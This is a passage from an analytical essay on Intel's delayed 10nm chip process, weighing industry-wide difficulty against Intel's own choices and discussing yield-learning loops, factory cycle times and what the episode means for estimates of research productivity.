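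The due date of 2015 is too early, however, because it is based on the number of nodes, and Intel's last two nodes each more than doubled density. AnandTech lists 16.5 million transistors per square millimetre for 22nm and 100.76 million for 10nm, a 6.1-fold increase. That is 2.6 doublings, which would take 5.2 years at two years each. On that schedule, 10nm was due in 2016 if 22nm is dated to 2011, or in 2017 if it is dated to 2012, as AnandTech does. On the same list, Intel's density doubled every 2.3 years between 2004 and 2012, and at that pace 10nm was not due until the end of 2017.

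The common delay could therefore be between a few months and three years. One to two years is a better estimate than three, because it is based on expecting Intel to keep the Moore's law pace of a doubling every two years.

Intel's own part of the delay depends on which chips one compares:

| Comparison | First competitor | Intel | Intel's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chip on sale | Phones with N7 chips, autumn 2018 | Cannon Lake, May 2018 | None |
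| Small processors in volume | TSMC N7, April 2018 | Ice Lake, mid-2019 | A little over a year |
| Server processors | AMD on N7, August 2019 | Ice Lake, April 2021 | 1 year 8 months |
| Intel's server chips and the first N7 chips | TSMC N7, April 2018 | Ice Lake, April 2021 | 3 years |
| More than 100 million transistors per square millimetre | TSMC N7+, second quarter of 2019 | Ice Lake, mid-2019 | A few months at most |
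| Processes called "10nm" | TSMC, around the start of 2017 | Ice Lake, mid-2019 | 2.5 years |

Several of these comparisons are unfair. Intel sold hardly any Cannon Lake chips. The three-year figure compares large server processors with phone chips. The last row compares processes by name, but Design & Reuse's *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* reports Intel's estimate that the foundries' 10nm processes had about half the density of its own. Fairer comparisons give a lag of one to two years. The server figure may still slightly overstate Intel's lag, since AMD had divided its processors into small chips.

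Intel's own delay looks longer under a stricter definition of "in volume." *Intel on the Brink of Death* (Patel, Doug and Xie, 2024) estimates that TSMC had sold more than half a million N7 wafers by the time Intel shipped 10nm products in volume. In 2021 Intel still made almost all its processors at 14nm, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How Intel Financialized and Lost Leadership in Semiconductor Fabrication*. If "in volume" means most of a company's output, the delay was at least three years.

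The choice of circuit can reverse the result. Intel's figure of 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre applies to its smallest cells. For the larger cells that fast processors need, AnandTech gives 80.6 million for Intel's 10nm, while WikiChip calculates about 65 million for N7. N7+ is 1.2 times as dense as N7, which would put it at about 78 million, still slightly below Intel. For fast processors, this suggests that Intel reached this density first and that its whole delay was common to the industry. Chips with large caches suggest the opposite, because the foundries' memory cells were smaller.

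For a typical mix of products, a reasonable division is one to two years for the industry and one to two for Intel.

### Was TSMC still a follower?

This division depends on TSMC's date being the earliest that any well-run company could have managed. But TSMC had trailed Intel for decades, and it may not have reached this density until 2018 only because it started from further back. If so, a well-run leader would have reached it sooner, and more of the delay would be due to Intel.

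TSMC was no longer following anyone by then. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018) forecast that it would take the lead from Intel that year. TSMC's later record therefore gives some idea of how fast a competent leader could move. If Intel had advanced two nodes from 2011 at the pace TSMC kept from N7 to N5 to N3, it would have finished in about mid-2016. By this measure, Intel was responsible for nearly two years of the supposedly common delay.

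Measuring transistor density instead of nodes gives a different answer. Even with the 10nm delay, Intel's density doubled every 3.1 years between 2011 and 2019, while TSMC's doubled only every 4.3 years after it took the lead. This makes it hard to argue that a company like TSMC, starting from Intel's position in 2011, would have reached 100 million transistors per square millimetre much before 2018. It does not show that Intel was well run, because the later nodes were harder. The objection justifies some doubt about the common part of the delay, but not a large correction.

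### Leadership, money and competition

Patel and colleagues blame Intel's part of the delay on a loss of technical leadership. They say Intel's culture began to decay under Paul Otellini, who became chief executive in 2005 and was the first without an engineering background. In their account, internal politics came to outweigh technical argument, and Intel later cut technical staff while its profits were high. Their evidence is mostly the recollections of former employees, along with Intel's total headcount, which fell in four of the seven years to 2020.

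The timing does not fit this explanation well, because Intel put the FinFET into production under Otellini in 2011, years before any competitor. A culture can decay slowly, but the explanation needs evidence that engineers objected to the 10nm target and were overruled, and nobody has published any. Patel and colleagues were also making a case, in the month Gelsinger left, that the board was incompetent and had been wrong to remove him.

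Share buybacks are a popular explanation because the sums are so large. The Institute for New Economic Thinking gives these totals:

| Intel's spending | 2011 to 2015 | 2016 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and equipment | $50 billion | $67 billion |
| Research and development | $53 billion | $66 billion |
| Share buybacks | $36 billion | $45 billion |
| Dividends | $22 billion | $27 billion |

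Spending on factories and research rose along with the buybacks. The institute accepts that buybacks had not left Intel short of cash for manufacturing. It instead blames poor "organizational learning" and argues that executives paid in shares had little incentive to improve it. The institute was campaigning for the US government to ban buybacks at chip companies that took subsidies. Its argument about incentives is plausible, but it offers no evidence linking executive pay to any decision about 10nm.

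Buybacks are a poor explanation for the original failure, although a participant in the discussion that Nenni started suggests that buybacks, dividends and acquisitions left Intel without the money for EUV machines. Intel spent $27.3 billion on buybacks from 2016 to 2019, while ASML's EUV orders from all customers in 2017 came to €2.8 billion. Intel could have afforded as many machines as ASML was able to build. Saving money after 2016 also could not have changed dimensions that Intel had probably chosen by 2013. Buybacks may have weakened the recovery, since Patel and colleagues calculate that Intel spent almost as much on them under Swan ($36 billion) as on capital investment ($38 billion).

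Weak competition is a better-supported explanation, at least for why Intel tolerated the delay. Nenni, who helps run the SemiWiki forum, says Intel did not previously face competitive pressure from AMD's products or TSMC's processes. He does not measure this, but Intel's profits support his claim. Its net income averaged $21 billion a year from 2018 to 2020, while 10nm was in trouble, and its executives said strong 14nm products gave them time.

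Weak competition does not explain Intel's density target, because a company without serious rivals has little need to attempt a 2.7-fold increase. Stronger competition did not quickly fix Intel's manufacturing problems either. AMD began selling server processors made on N7 in August 2019, and a year later Intel announced the 7nm delay.

### Designs tied to one process

Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, rejects the buyback explanation and blames a strategy that had worked well for almost three decades. Intel developed its processes and processors together, using its own design software and rules, so it could forbid its designers to use shapes that were hard to print. This helped it introduce new materials and transistors early, and Rumelt estimates that it stayed about 18 months ahead of its competitors from 1990 to 2009. Rumelt studies business strategy and has no apparent interest in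 protecting anyone at Intel, although the case suits his theme that a coherent strategy has hidden drawbacks.

Designing and manufacturing its own chips became a handicap for Intel when the 10nm process failed. Intel had designed its new processors for 10nm and could not easily move them to 14nm or to another company's factory. The arrangement also weakened an early warning of trouble, which was complaints from chip designers. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* suggests that Intel's manufacturing side could make the designers "bend to their will", which would not work with outside customers. A foundry that demanded two versions of every cell, as Intel's 10nm did, would have heard complaints from its customers long before production.

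Rumelt also claims that Intel's private tools and rules helped cause mask defects at 7nm. He gives no source for this, and Intel never said which step was at fault. His broader argument is more convincing, but it doesn't explain the delays by itself, because Intel worked the same way when its nodes were on time. Close ties between design and process did serious damage only once the process became difficult enough to fail.

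### Slowness to change course

Intel's best-documented failing is that it kept to its plan for so long. It announced the first delay in 2015 and was still defending the same density target in July 2018. The participant who blamed management says that Intel's process engineers did not explain the problem clearly enough for the product groups to change their plans, so Intel kept patching its old process and products. This is one person's recollection, but it matches what Intel sold in those years.

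Intel's leaders have described related faults. Swan said that Intel was encouraging its units to share more information (Fortune, 2019). In 2022 Kelleher stressed the need for contingency plans, and in 2026 Zinsner was still describing resistance to sharing yield data. Swan and Zinsner had joined Intel from outside, so they could blame habits they had not created. That was harder for Kelleher, who told Cutress that she had jointly led Intel's technology and manufacturing group before taking over process development. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®–TSMC'S True Cost*, also complains of bureaucracy and slow decisions at Intel, but he was writing in 2025 and does not show that the same was true when Intel chose its 10nm target.

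Intel's repair of 10nm took four years from the first announcement, and a redesign with wider wires that started in 2015 might have finished sooner. Sticking with 10nm may still have looked sensible each time Intel considered it, because both a redesign and a switch to EUV would probably have looked slower than a repair.

### How difficulty and ambition multiply

An ambitious target adds a longer delay on a harder node, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a process is ready for sale at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A modest design starts at 0.4, so engineers have to halve its defect density twice. An ambitious design starts at 1.6, so they have to halve it four times. Each halving takes six months on an easy node and twelve on a hard one, because wafers go through more steps and each fault is harder to trace. The ambitious design therefore takes 12 months longer than the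 modest one on the easy node and 24 months longer on the hard node.

| | Modest design | Ambitious design |
|---|---|---|
| Easy node | 12 months | 24 months |
| Hard node | 24 months | 48 months |

Difficulty alone adds 12 months and ambition alone adds 12, but together they add 36. The extra 12 months come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two causes. Comparing two companies on the same hard node, such as Intel's 10nm and TSMC's N7, attributes those months to the more ambitious company, while comparing Intel's 14nm and 10nm, two ambitious steps of about the same size, attributes them to difficulty. The one to two years that the TSMC comparison assigns to Intel are therefore the time a more modest target might have saved on this node. The same target would have delayed Intel less on an easier one.

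A company that takes large steps also discovers its mistakes later. The chip analyst Scotten Jones (2022), in *Can Intel Catch TSMC in 2025?*, counts four new nodes each from TSMC and Samsung between 2014 and 2019, and two from Intel. Each of Intel's steps was larger, but the foundries' four steps together raised density by more than Intel's two. TechPowerUp quotes Intel comparing its approach to a grand slam in baseball, while its competitors were "hitting really solid singles". According to WikiChip, TSMC planned its 10nm process as a short-lived node for learning how to make N7. Intel had no learning node between 14nm and 10nm.

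Intel's later choices suggest that it came to see the 10nm design as too complicated. Another participant in Nenni's discussion recalls two wiring changes that Intel described for Intel 4. Intel placed the vertical connections on a regular grid, and it changed the ratio between gates and wires so that it no longer needed two versions of each cell. Both changes simplified the process independently of EUV.

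The other companies' results fit this explanation only loosely. TSMC's N5 introduced two major changes and was on time, perhaps because TSMC was already trying out EUV on N7+. Samsung's 3nm process introduced only one and was a year late. A new transistor may be harder to master than a new way of printing wires, and Samsung may have been less skilled than TSMC or had fewer customers to learn from. The number of new techniques roughly indicates the risk a company is taking, but it cannot be used to predict how late a process will be.

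## Why a larger budget did not shorten the delay

Intel had the largest research budget in the industry while 10nm was late, yet it took four years to get from the first announced postponement to volume production. Money could buy engineers, machines and wafers, but it could do much less to shorten the months each wafer spent in the factory, and engineers often needed the result of one run before they could plan the next.

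### One run at a time

A new process starts with too many defects, and engineers remove them through repeated trials. They send a batch of wafers through the factory, test the finished chips and look for a pattern in the failures. They may cut open a few failed chips to find the physical fault. Then they change a step, such as the length of an etch, and send another batch through to see whether the change worked and whether it caused another problem.

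A batch usually holds 25 wafers and goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. Factories measure their speed in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, who studies factory operations at Berkeley, told the magazine in 2017 that an average factory took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website that collected published figures, gives a range of 1 to 2 days. The number of layers had grown from 40 or 50 at 28nm to an expected 80 to 85 at 7nm without EUV.

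Suppose engineers need 30 days between runs to test the chips, diagnose the fault and prepare the change (an invented figure). Doubling the number of masks then has this effect:

| | 40 masks | 80 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the factory at 1.5 days per layer | 60 days | 120 days |
| Time for the whole loop | 90 days | 150 days |
| Loops per year | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Loops per year at 0.8 days per layer | 5.9 | 3.9 |

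In practice engineers do better than this. They start new batches all the time, give different wafers in a batch different versions of a step, inspect wafers partway through, and test a few layers separately. But some faults show up only in an electrical test of the finished chip, so engineers have to wait for the full run to find them.

Multi-patterning therefore added defects to Intel's process and slowed the work of removing them. Splitting a layer's pattern between two masks roughly doubles the time the layer takes, and using three masks triples it. Spacer patterning adds less time because one exposure forms all the lines, but the cuts still need their own masks. One engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that a quadruple-patterned layer with three cuts could take 60 operations. Shilov noted in 2018 that multi-patterning was lengthening Intel's manufacturing cycle.

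Suppose each loop removes a fifth of the remaining defects and the process is ready at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Starting from 1 defect per square centimetre, engineers need about ten loops, which take 2.5 years with 40 masks and 4.2 years with 80. If the extra steps also double the starting defects, they need 13 loops, which take 5.5 years. In this example, the slower loops alone add 1.7 years, while the extra defects alone add nine months.

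But TSMC's loops were slow too. SemiWiki estimates that Intel's 10nm process needed about 11% more masks than TSMC's N7, which implies roughly nine extra layers, or two more weeks per run. That would reduce Intel's loops from 2.4 to 2.2 a year, which explains very little of its lag behind TSMC. Intel probably lost more time from needing more loops, because it was debugging several unfamiliar techniques at once.

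EUV might have helped both companies. Michael Lercel of ASML, which sells the EUV machines, estimated that they could take at least a month off the cycle at 7nm. In the example, that would raise the number of loops from 2.4 to 3 a year. A reader of the article objected that the machines were still too slow to save any time. Whether they saved time probably depended on how many a factory had, because a week's wait for a machine would cancel the time a batch saved by skipping ten steps.

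### Queues and crowding

Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for a machine. In *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, SemiWiki forum member jms_embedded calculated from published figures that machines handle a wafer for only about 5 to 16 hours per layer. That comes to 17 to 53 days for 80 layers, compared with 120 days in the example. Lercel said a factory can reach these raw processing times if it runs far below capacity.

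Intel could therefore have sped up the work somewhat by filling its development factory with machines and leaving many of them idle. It may have done so, since companies commonly give urgent batches priority, but it has not published its development cycle times.

Hiring more researchers without adding machines can make things worse. A rule called Little's law gives the average time a batch spends in a factory:

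time in factory = batches in progress / batches finished per month

With 12,000 batches in progress and 4,000 finished each month, a batch takes three months. If the machines are already fully occupied and new staff start enough experiments to put 24,000 batches in progress, the factory still finishes only 4,000 a month. Each batch then takes six months, so its results arrive three months later.

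Crowding of this kind is one reason why λ, the exponent on research effort in Jones's equation, can be below 1. In the 150-day loop above, wafers spend 120 days in the factory and engineers spend 30 days on their own work. Doubling the staff can at best halve the 30 days, which shortens the loop to 135 days and makes progress 11% faster. The implied exponent is

λ = log₂(150 / 135) = 0.15

How much a larger budget could shorten this loop depends on what the money buys as well as the amount. Even an unlimited staff could make the loop only 25% faster. If Intel had also doubled its machines, and this had cut the time in the factory to 80 days, the loop would have taken 95 days and λ would have been 0.66.

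Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research spending that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". This finding supports a λ below 1 in general, but not a value as low as 0.15. The 0.15 figure describes one team debugging one process over a few years. With more time, a company can build another development line or try a different design.

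TSMC got more out of extra staff by having them work in shifts. In 2014 it assigned over 400 researchers to its 10nm process in three shifts, with 30% more base pay and 50% higher bonuses than their colleagues, according to *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014). Working around the clock speeds up a sequence of experiments because someone can examine a wafer at three in the morning instead of leaving it until nine. If it cut the engineers' share of the loop from 30 days to 10, the loop would be 15% faster. TSMC aimed to begin production in 2016 and began around the start of 2017, only slightly late. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the night shifts contributed, and TSMC's 10nm process was also much easier than Intel's.

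### Learning from production

Engineers keep finding and removing defects after a process enters volume production. Economists measure the result as a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a chip falls each time cumulative output doubles.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from market prices and each company's market share. The learning rate averaged 20%. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one more, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Little of the learning carried over to the next generation of chips.

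Foundries make a much wider variety of products than memory companies. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about their foundry orders between 2004 and 2019. They too inferred costs from prices, after allowing for wages, competition and differences between chips. Their estimate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience:

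| Experience that counts | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last version, in which a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a wafer of the same technology made abroad. The survey recorded each foundry's country but not its name, so they treat each country as a single company. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for the United States. They acknowledge that some of what they measure as learning from abroad may come from better equipment, which reaches every foundry through suppliers such as ASML.

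Both studies treat output as the source of learning, but *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) concluded that yields improved through deliberate engineering work rather than automatically with volume. It also found that new processes slowed the improvement of existing ones by drawing away scarce engineers. This could easily have happened at Intel, which was repairing 10nm, developing 7nm and releasing improved versions of 14nm in the same few years.

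Hatch and Mowery also found that companies lose some knowledge when they move a process from development to a production factory, and lose less if the two sites are close together and have the same equipment. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 2001) similarly stresses the need to copy complex routines from one site to the other. Intel seems to have handled these transfers well. Kelleher, who spent much of her career on them, told Cutress that the development group stays responsible until all the factories match. A bad transfer is therefore an unlikely cause of the 10nm delay.

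### The missing phone business

A popular explanation for TSMC's lead is that phone orders gave it more practice than Intel could get. Slashdot's *How a Decision by Apple 15 Years Ago Hurts Intel Now* traces TSMC's "learning curve advantage" to Apple's 2005 decision to use ARM's processor architecture instead of Intel's. Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said that Apple had offered less than Intel's forecast cost for the chip. According to *Intel's Disruption Is Now Complete*, he admitted that the forecast was wrong and that the volume was "100x what anyone thought". The Chip Letter's *How Intel Missed the iPhone* disputes the usual story that Intel turned the iPhone down purely on price, but either way Intel ended up without a large phone business.

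The learning studies suggest that volume on this scale is valuable. Suppose TSMC has made 500,000 wafers on a process and Intel has made 50,000 on a comparable one. In the preferred model of Goldberg and colleagues, a wafer made abroad counts for 0.14 of a foundry's own, so Intel's experience is

50,000 + 0.14 × 500,000 = 120,000 wafers

and TSMC's is 507,000, or 4.2 times as much. Their estimates imply that TSMC's cost per wafer would be 40% lower. If companies learned nothing from each other, it would be 56% lower. This calculation leaves out what each company learned from its other processes.

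TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) reports that the company reached its billionth 7nm chip in July 2020, across well over 100 products, and says that production on this scale improves quality and helps TSMC advance the technology. SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC* estimates that Apple has taken more than half of the early output of each new TSMC process since 20nm, and argues that Apple "effectively funded the yield learning curve".

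The timing is a problem for this explanation, though. N7 was ready for volume production in April 2018, before TSMC could learn from making it in volume, so phone orders could have helped only through experience with earlier processes. Studies disagree about how well experience carries over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found little effect in memory chips, while Goldberg and colleagues found a moderate one in foundries. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that companies with production experience of one generation were more likely to adopt the next, but found no such benefit from older generations.

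TSMC's experience with 10nm phone chips probably helped with N7, but Intel also had plenty of experience with the generation before its 10nm, since it was making almost all its processors at 14nm. Apple's large orders at TSMC began with the 20nm node in 2014, by which time Intel had probably settled the dimensions of 10nm. Phone volume explains why TSMC pulled further ahead after 2018 better than it explains why Intel was late. By 2020, as Patel and colleagues point out, TSMC was shipping tens of thousands of 5nm wafers a month to Apple and Huawei while Intel's 10nm was still at low volume.

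Intel could also have paid for some of the missing practice by making wafers purely to find defects. If a wafer cost $10,000 to make (an invented figure), 10,000 wafers a month would have cost $1.2 billion a year, less than a tenth of Intel's research budget in 2017. But if Hatch and Mowery are right, Intel would have run short of experienced engineers to study the wafers before it ran short of money to make them. Test wafers would also have lacked the variety of TSMC's 100 products, each of which could expose a different weakness.

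A phone business might have helped Intel more by giving it a market for chips made on an unfinished process. Intel expected its early 10nm transistors to save power but run slower, which might have suited a phone. Intel did have a chip as small as a phone processor in 2018, the dual-core Cannon Lake, but its customers had little reason to buy many. Gelsinger later did something similar without phones. He described using Meteor Lake, a laptop processor, to "get down the learning curve" before Intel made large server chips, according to Stratechery's *Intel’s Humbling*.

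### What better research could have sped up

More researchers, better simulation or automated research could have shortened the delay by making each loop faster or by reducing the number of loops. The largest gains would have come from reducing the number of loops by choosing better experiments. In the 150-day example, removing all the human work would make progress 1.25 times as fast, while predicting results well enough to skip half the experiments would make it twice as fast. Doing both would make it 2.5 times as fast.

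Software can simulate how a pattern will print before anyone makes the mask, and it can search test results for a link between dead chips and a particular machine. A survey quoted in Semiconductor Engineering estimated that preparing and making a mask took about nine and a half days at 10nm and 7nm, and faster computing shortens part of that. Simulation is least reliable where engineers have few measurements to check it against. Intel was the first company to put cobalt wires and its new gate contacts into mass production, so it had to collect most of those measurements from its own wafers.

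Other parts of the work depended on suppliers. Intel's engineers could not have perfected ASML's EUV light source by working harder on 10nm. After delivery, an EUV machine usually takes about six months to install and tune, by the figure Cutress gave Kelleher. She planned to save time on the next model by running Intel's experiments in ASML's laboratory before Intel had its own machine.

Intel's statements give a rough idea of when better research would have helped most. Ice Lake shipped a little over a year after Krzanich said that Intel had identified the fixes for 10nm, which is enough time for fewer than three loops of 150 days. If Krzanich was right, Intel spent most of that year putting known fixes through the factory, and better ideas would have saved little time. Better ideas could have saved more time between 2015 and 2018, when Intel was still looking for the causes. But Krzanich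 had a strong incentive to sound confident, and Intel may still have been looking for the causes after he spoke.

### Paying for a second design

Intel could have used a larger budget to develop a second, easier version of 10nm alongside the first. Two designs can go through the loop at the same time because neither has to wait for the other's results.

Suppose a design is equally likely to take two years or five. One design takes 3.5 years on average. With two independent designs, Intel waits five years only if both are slow, which happens one time in four, so the average falls to

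0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.75 years

Doubling the staff speeds up progress by 27% if the added people work on a second design, compared with 11% if everyone works on the same one, and the implied λ rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The benefit is greatest when nobody knows which design will work, and disappears if both fail for the same reason. A useful fallback for 10nm would have needed wires wide enough for double patterning, and probably copper instead of cobalt.

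If Intel had started such a design in July 2015 and finished it in three years, it would have been ready about a year before Ice Lake. Intel could have afforded it, given what it spent on share buybacks. Experienced engineers and time on the development machines would have been harder to find than the money, and taking them from the original design would have delayed that design. Intel's processor designers would also have had to prepare layouts for both versions, or start new ones when the company switched.

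ICLE argues that money alone cannot supply the know-how and coordination that a new process needs. A second design would have needed them too, but Intel had many of the necessary people and had just brought 14nm into production. Approving the project in time would have been harder. In July 2015 Intel expected 10nm to be one year late, so a second design that would take three years would have looked like a waste of several billion dollars.

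## What the episode does to estimates of research productivity

Economists who estimate the returns to research usually study a whole industry over several decades, not one company over a few years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate for chips. Intel spent more than any other company in the industry, so if it wasted a growing share of its budget, such an estimate could overstate how much harder research became across the industry.

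### An 18-fold rise in research

Bloom and colleagues added up research spending from 1971 to 2014 at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 semiconductor equipment makers. They included companies that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would understate early research and exaggerate the growth in research since then. To convert the total into research input, they divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree.

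"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by Moore's law, as a doubling of the number of transistors on a processor every two years, or a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. The paper assumes that this rate has stayed constant since 1971 and notes that any recent slowdown would only strengthen its finding that research productivity has fallen. The number of transistors per processor also rises when chips get larger, so it slightly overstates the growth of density.

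Research input rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while the growth rate of chips did not change. The average researcher was therefore adding one-eighteenth as much to that growth in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The 2020 journal version has the same figures, according to *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a summary by its publisher, the American Economic Association.

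The returns to research, r, follow from the same numbers. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is a continuous growth rate of ln(18) / 43 = 6.7% a year, so

r = 35 / 6.7 = 5.2

Each doubling of research input yielded about five doublings of the transistor count. Bloom and colleagues report the same result as a β of 0.2, assuming that λ is 1. If λ were 0.75, which they also tried, β would be about 0.15, but r would stay the same because it depends only on the two growth rates.

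They chose a λ of 1 partly because dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. They also expected crowding to matter less when research grows gradually than when it doubles in a year. The very low λ in the example of Intel's 150-day loop describes a sudden doubling, so it doesn't contradict their choice.

Returns to research are unusually high in chips, even though chips are the paper's leading example of falling research productivity. Research productivity fell more slowly in the US economy as a whole, by 5.3% a year, but the economy's β was 3.4, which implies an r of only 0.3. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes 0.32 from the journal version and reports 0.25 from its own replication. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because the industry added researchers quickly and moved through many doublings,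 each only slightly harder than the last.

### Which research to count

The result depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions, and the values of r below divide 21.5 doublings of the transistor count by the doublings of research input in each:

| Research counted, 1971 to 2014 | Increase in input | Fall in productivity per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
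| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The narrow versions multiply each company's research budget by the share of its patents that cover semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. At 8%, only $0.9 billion of Intel's $11.5 billion budget for 2014 would count, about half of what TSMC spent on research that year. This is probably too little, since Intel was developing its own leading-edge processes. The broad versions count the whole budgets of semiconductor companies such as Intel, including work on processor design and software, so they probably count too much. The right value of r for the industry probably lies between the two, somewhere from 4.6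 to 7.2.

The alarming figures for Intel alone mostly reflect its growth from a small company into a large one. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the research in the data. To become the leader, it had to increase its research much faster than the industry did, however well it spent the money. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline at 149 public companies they could follow for four decades. Research productivity at those companies, measured against growth in sales, fell by 12.3% a year.

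### Ricón's objection

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, reworked the chip data in 2020. He found that Intel was by far the largest spender and wondered whether the data really showed that "some companies are getting worse at it". He also questioned the list of companies, which included Broadcom and Analog Devices but, as far as he could see, not Nvidia.

AMD's progress seemed to support Ricón's suspicion. By one benchmark of single-core speed, its processors had become six times as fast since 2016, while Intel's had become 1.5 times as fast. AMD's research budget had barely grown. Ricón conceded that AMD might have benefited from what Intel had already learned. AMD also started from a much slower processor and used TSMC's factories, so the comparison is weak evidence of how productive its researchers were.

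He then removed Intel and counted only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, which improve manufacturing but don't design processors. Their spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8.1-fold after he divided it by American wages. Since the narrow estimate also gives an 8-fold increase, Ricón concluded that the original result stands. His result is stronger than he suggests, because his 8-fold increase took 20 years and the narrow estimate's took 43.

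To calculate r for TSMC and its suppliers, one also needs the growth in transistors over those 20 years. Ricón treats 35% as an annual increase, which compounds to 1.35^20, or 404-fold. A doubling every two years gives 2^10, or 1,024-fold. The difference arises because 35% is a continuous rate in the original paper. The two versions give

r = log₂(404) / log₂(8.1) = 8.7 / 3.0 = 2.9

r = log₂(1,024) / log₂(8.1) = 10 / 3.0 = 3.3

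Both are well below 5.2, so leaving Intel out makes the returns to research look worse. If Intel's waste had been distorting the estimate, leaving the company out should have made the returns look better.

But the comparison is unfair to TSMC, which was still a small company in 1995 and followed Intel for most of the next 20 years. The calculation credits TSMC and its suppliers with progress at a frontier that Intel was setting. Intel's own spending rose 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, or about 3.6-fold after adjusting for wages. A doubling every two years gives 9.5 doublings over those 19 years, so r is about 5.1. Intel's research was therefore growing at about the same rate as the industry's had since 1971. The 347-fold increase came mainly from its early years.

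Some of Ricón's figures also need correcting. He gives total research spending by TSMC and its suppliers as $1.26 billion in 2015, but TSMC alone had spent $1.9 billion the year before. His data may include only part of each budget, in which case the growth rate could still be roughly right. As a check, he adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of wages and again found an increase of about 8-fold. But he used a price increase of 80%, and he gives inflation for the period as 55.5%. Using 55.5%, spending rises 10-fold and r is 3.0.

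He claims that no plausible selection of companies gives constant research productivity. AMD alone comes close, since its budget rose only about 1.3-fold after adjusting for wages, which would imply an r of almost 30. But that number is meaningless because AMD sold its factories in 2009, and other companies then paid for the manufacturing research behind its chips. It shows that the method can go badly wrong when it counts a company's progress but leaves out research that other companies paid for.

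Ricón ends by suggesting that steady progress may always have required exponentially growing effort, in which case falling productivity doesn't mean that science has deteriorated. This fits the estimate of r, which describes how much extra effort progress needs, not whether anyone is to blame.

### When waste looks like difficulty

Jones's equation shows when wasted research can distort r. Let u be the share of research that is useful, so that the effective input is uI. Then

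growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (uI)^λ = (θu^λ) · A^(−β) · I^λ

If u is constant, the waste only replaces θ with a smaller constant, θu^λ. An industry that always wastes half of its research reaches each level of density later than it could have, but doubling its budget still produces the same number of doublings of density. Both exponents and r are unchanged, so a constant rate of waste throughout Intel's history would not affect the estimate.

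The estimate changes if waste grows. Suppose u falls at a rate of w a year. Useful research then grows more slowly than spending, and the true value is

r = growth rate of A / (growth rate of I − w)

An economist who ignores w divides by too large a number and gets too low an r. With the industry's figures and a useful share that shrinks by 1% a year, the true r is 35 / 5.7 = 6.1 instead of 5.2. A shrinking useful share and rising difficulty both make each doubling need more research than the last, so data on spending and density alone can't separate the two causes. Separating them requires other evidence, such as a comparison between companies working on the same node.

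Growing waste could not plausibly explain the whole decline in research productivity. If chips had not become harder to improve since 1971, the useful share of research would have had to fall to one-eighteenth of its original value. Even if no research was wasted in 1971, 94% would have been wasted by 2014.

Intel alone could have caused only a small part of the distortion. Suppose that Intel, with about 22% of the industry's research spending, wasted none of its research budget in 1971 and half of it by the end of the period. The useful share of the industry's spending would have fallen from 100% to 89%, or by 0.27% a year over 43 years. The true r would be 5.4 instead of 5.2, a smaller difference than the one between counting research narrowly and counting it broadly.

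The same waste matters more in a short series. If it appeared over ten years, the useful share would fall by about 1.2% a year, and a true r of 6.3 would be measured as 5.2. An estimate that starts shortly before a large company's crisis and ends during it therefore needs a correction that a 43-year estimate does not need.

A forecaster should correct for waste that came from a few managers' poor choices, but not for waste that grows with difficulty, as Intel's seems to have done. In that case u itself depends on the technology. If u falls in proportion to A^(−γ), the equation becomes

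growth rate of A = θ · A^(−(β + λγ)) · I^λ

and the returns to research are λ / (β + λγ). With λ at 1, β at 0.15 and γ at 0.05 (invented values), r is 5. Removing the waste would raise it to 6.7, but no real industry would achieve those returns unless it also found a way to stop making mistakes on hard nodes. The lower number is the right one for predicting what a larger budget will buy under similar management. The higher one would suit a forecast in which automated research also improved how companies choose their targets and respond to bad news.

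### The frontier follows the best company

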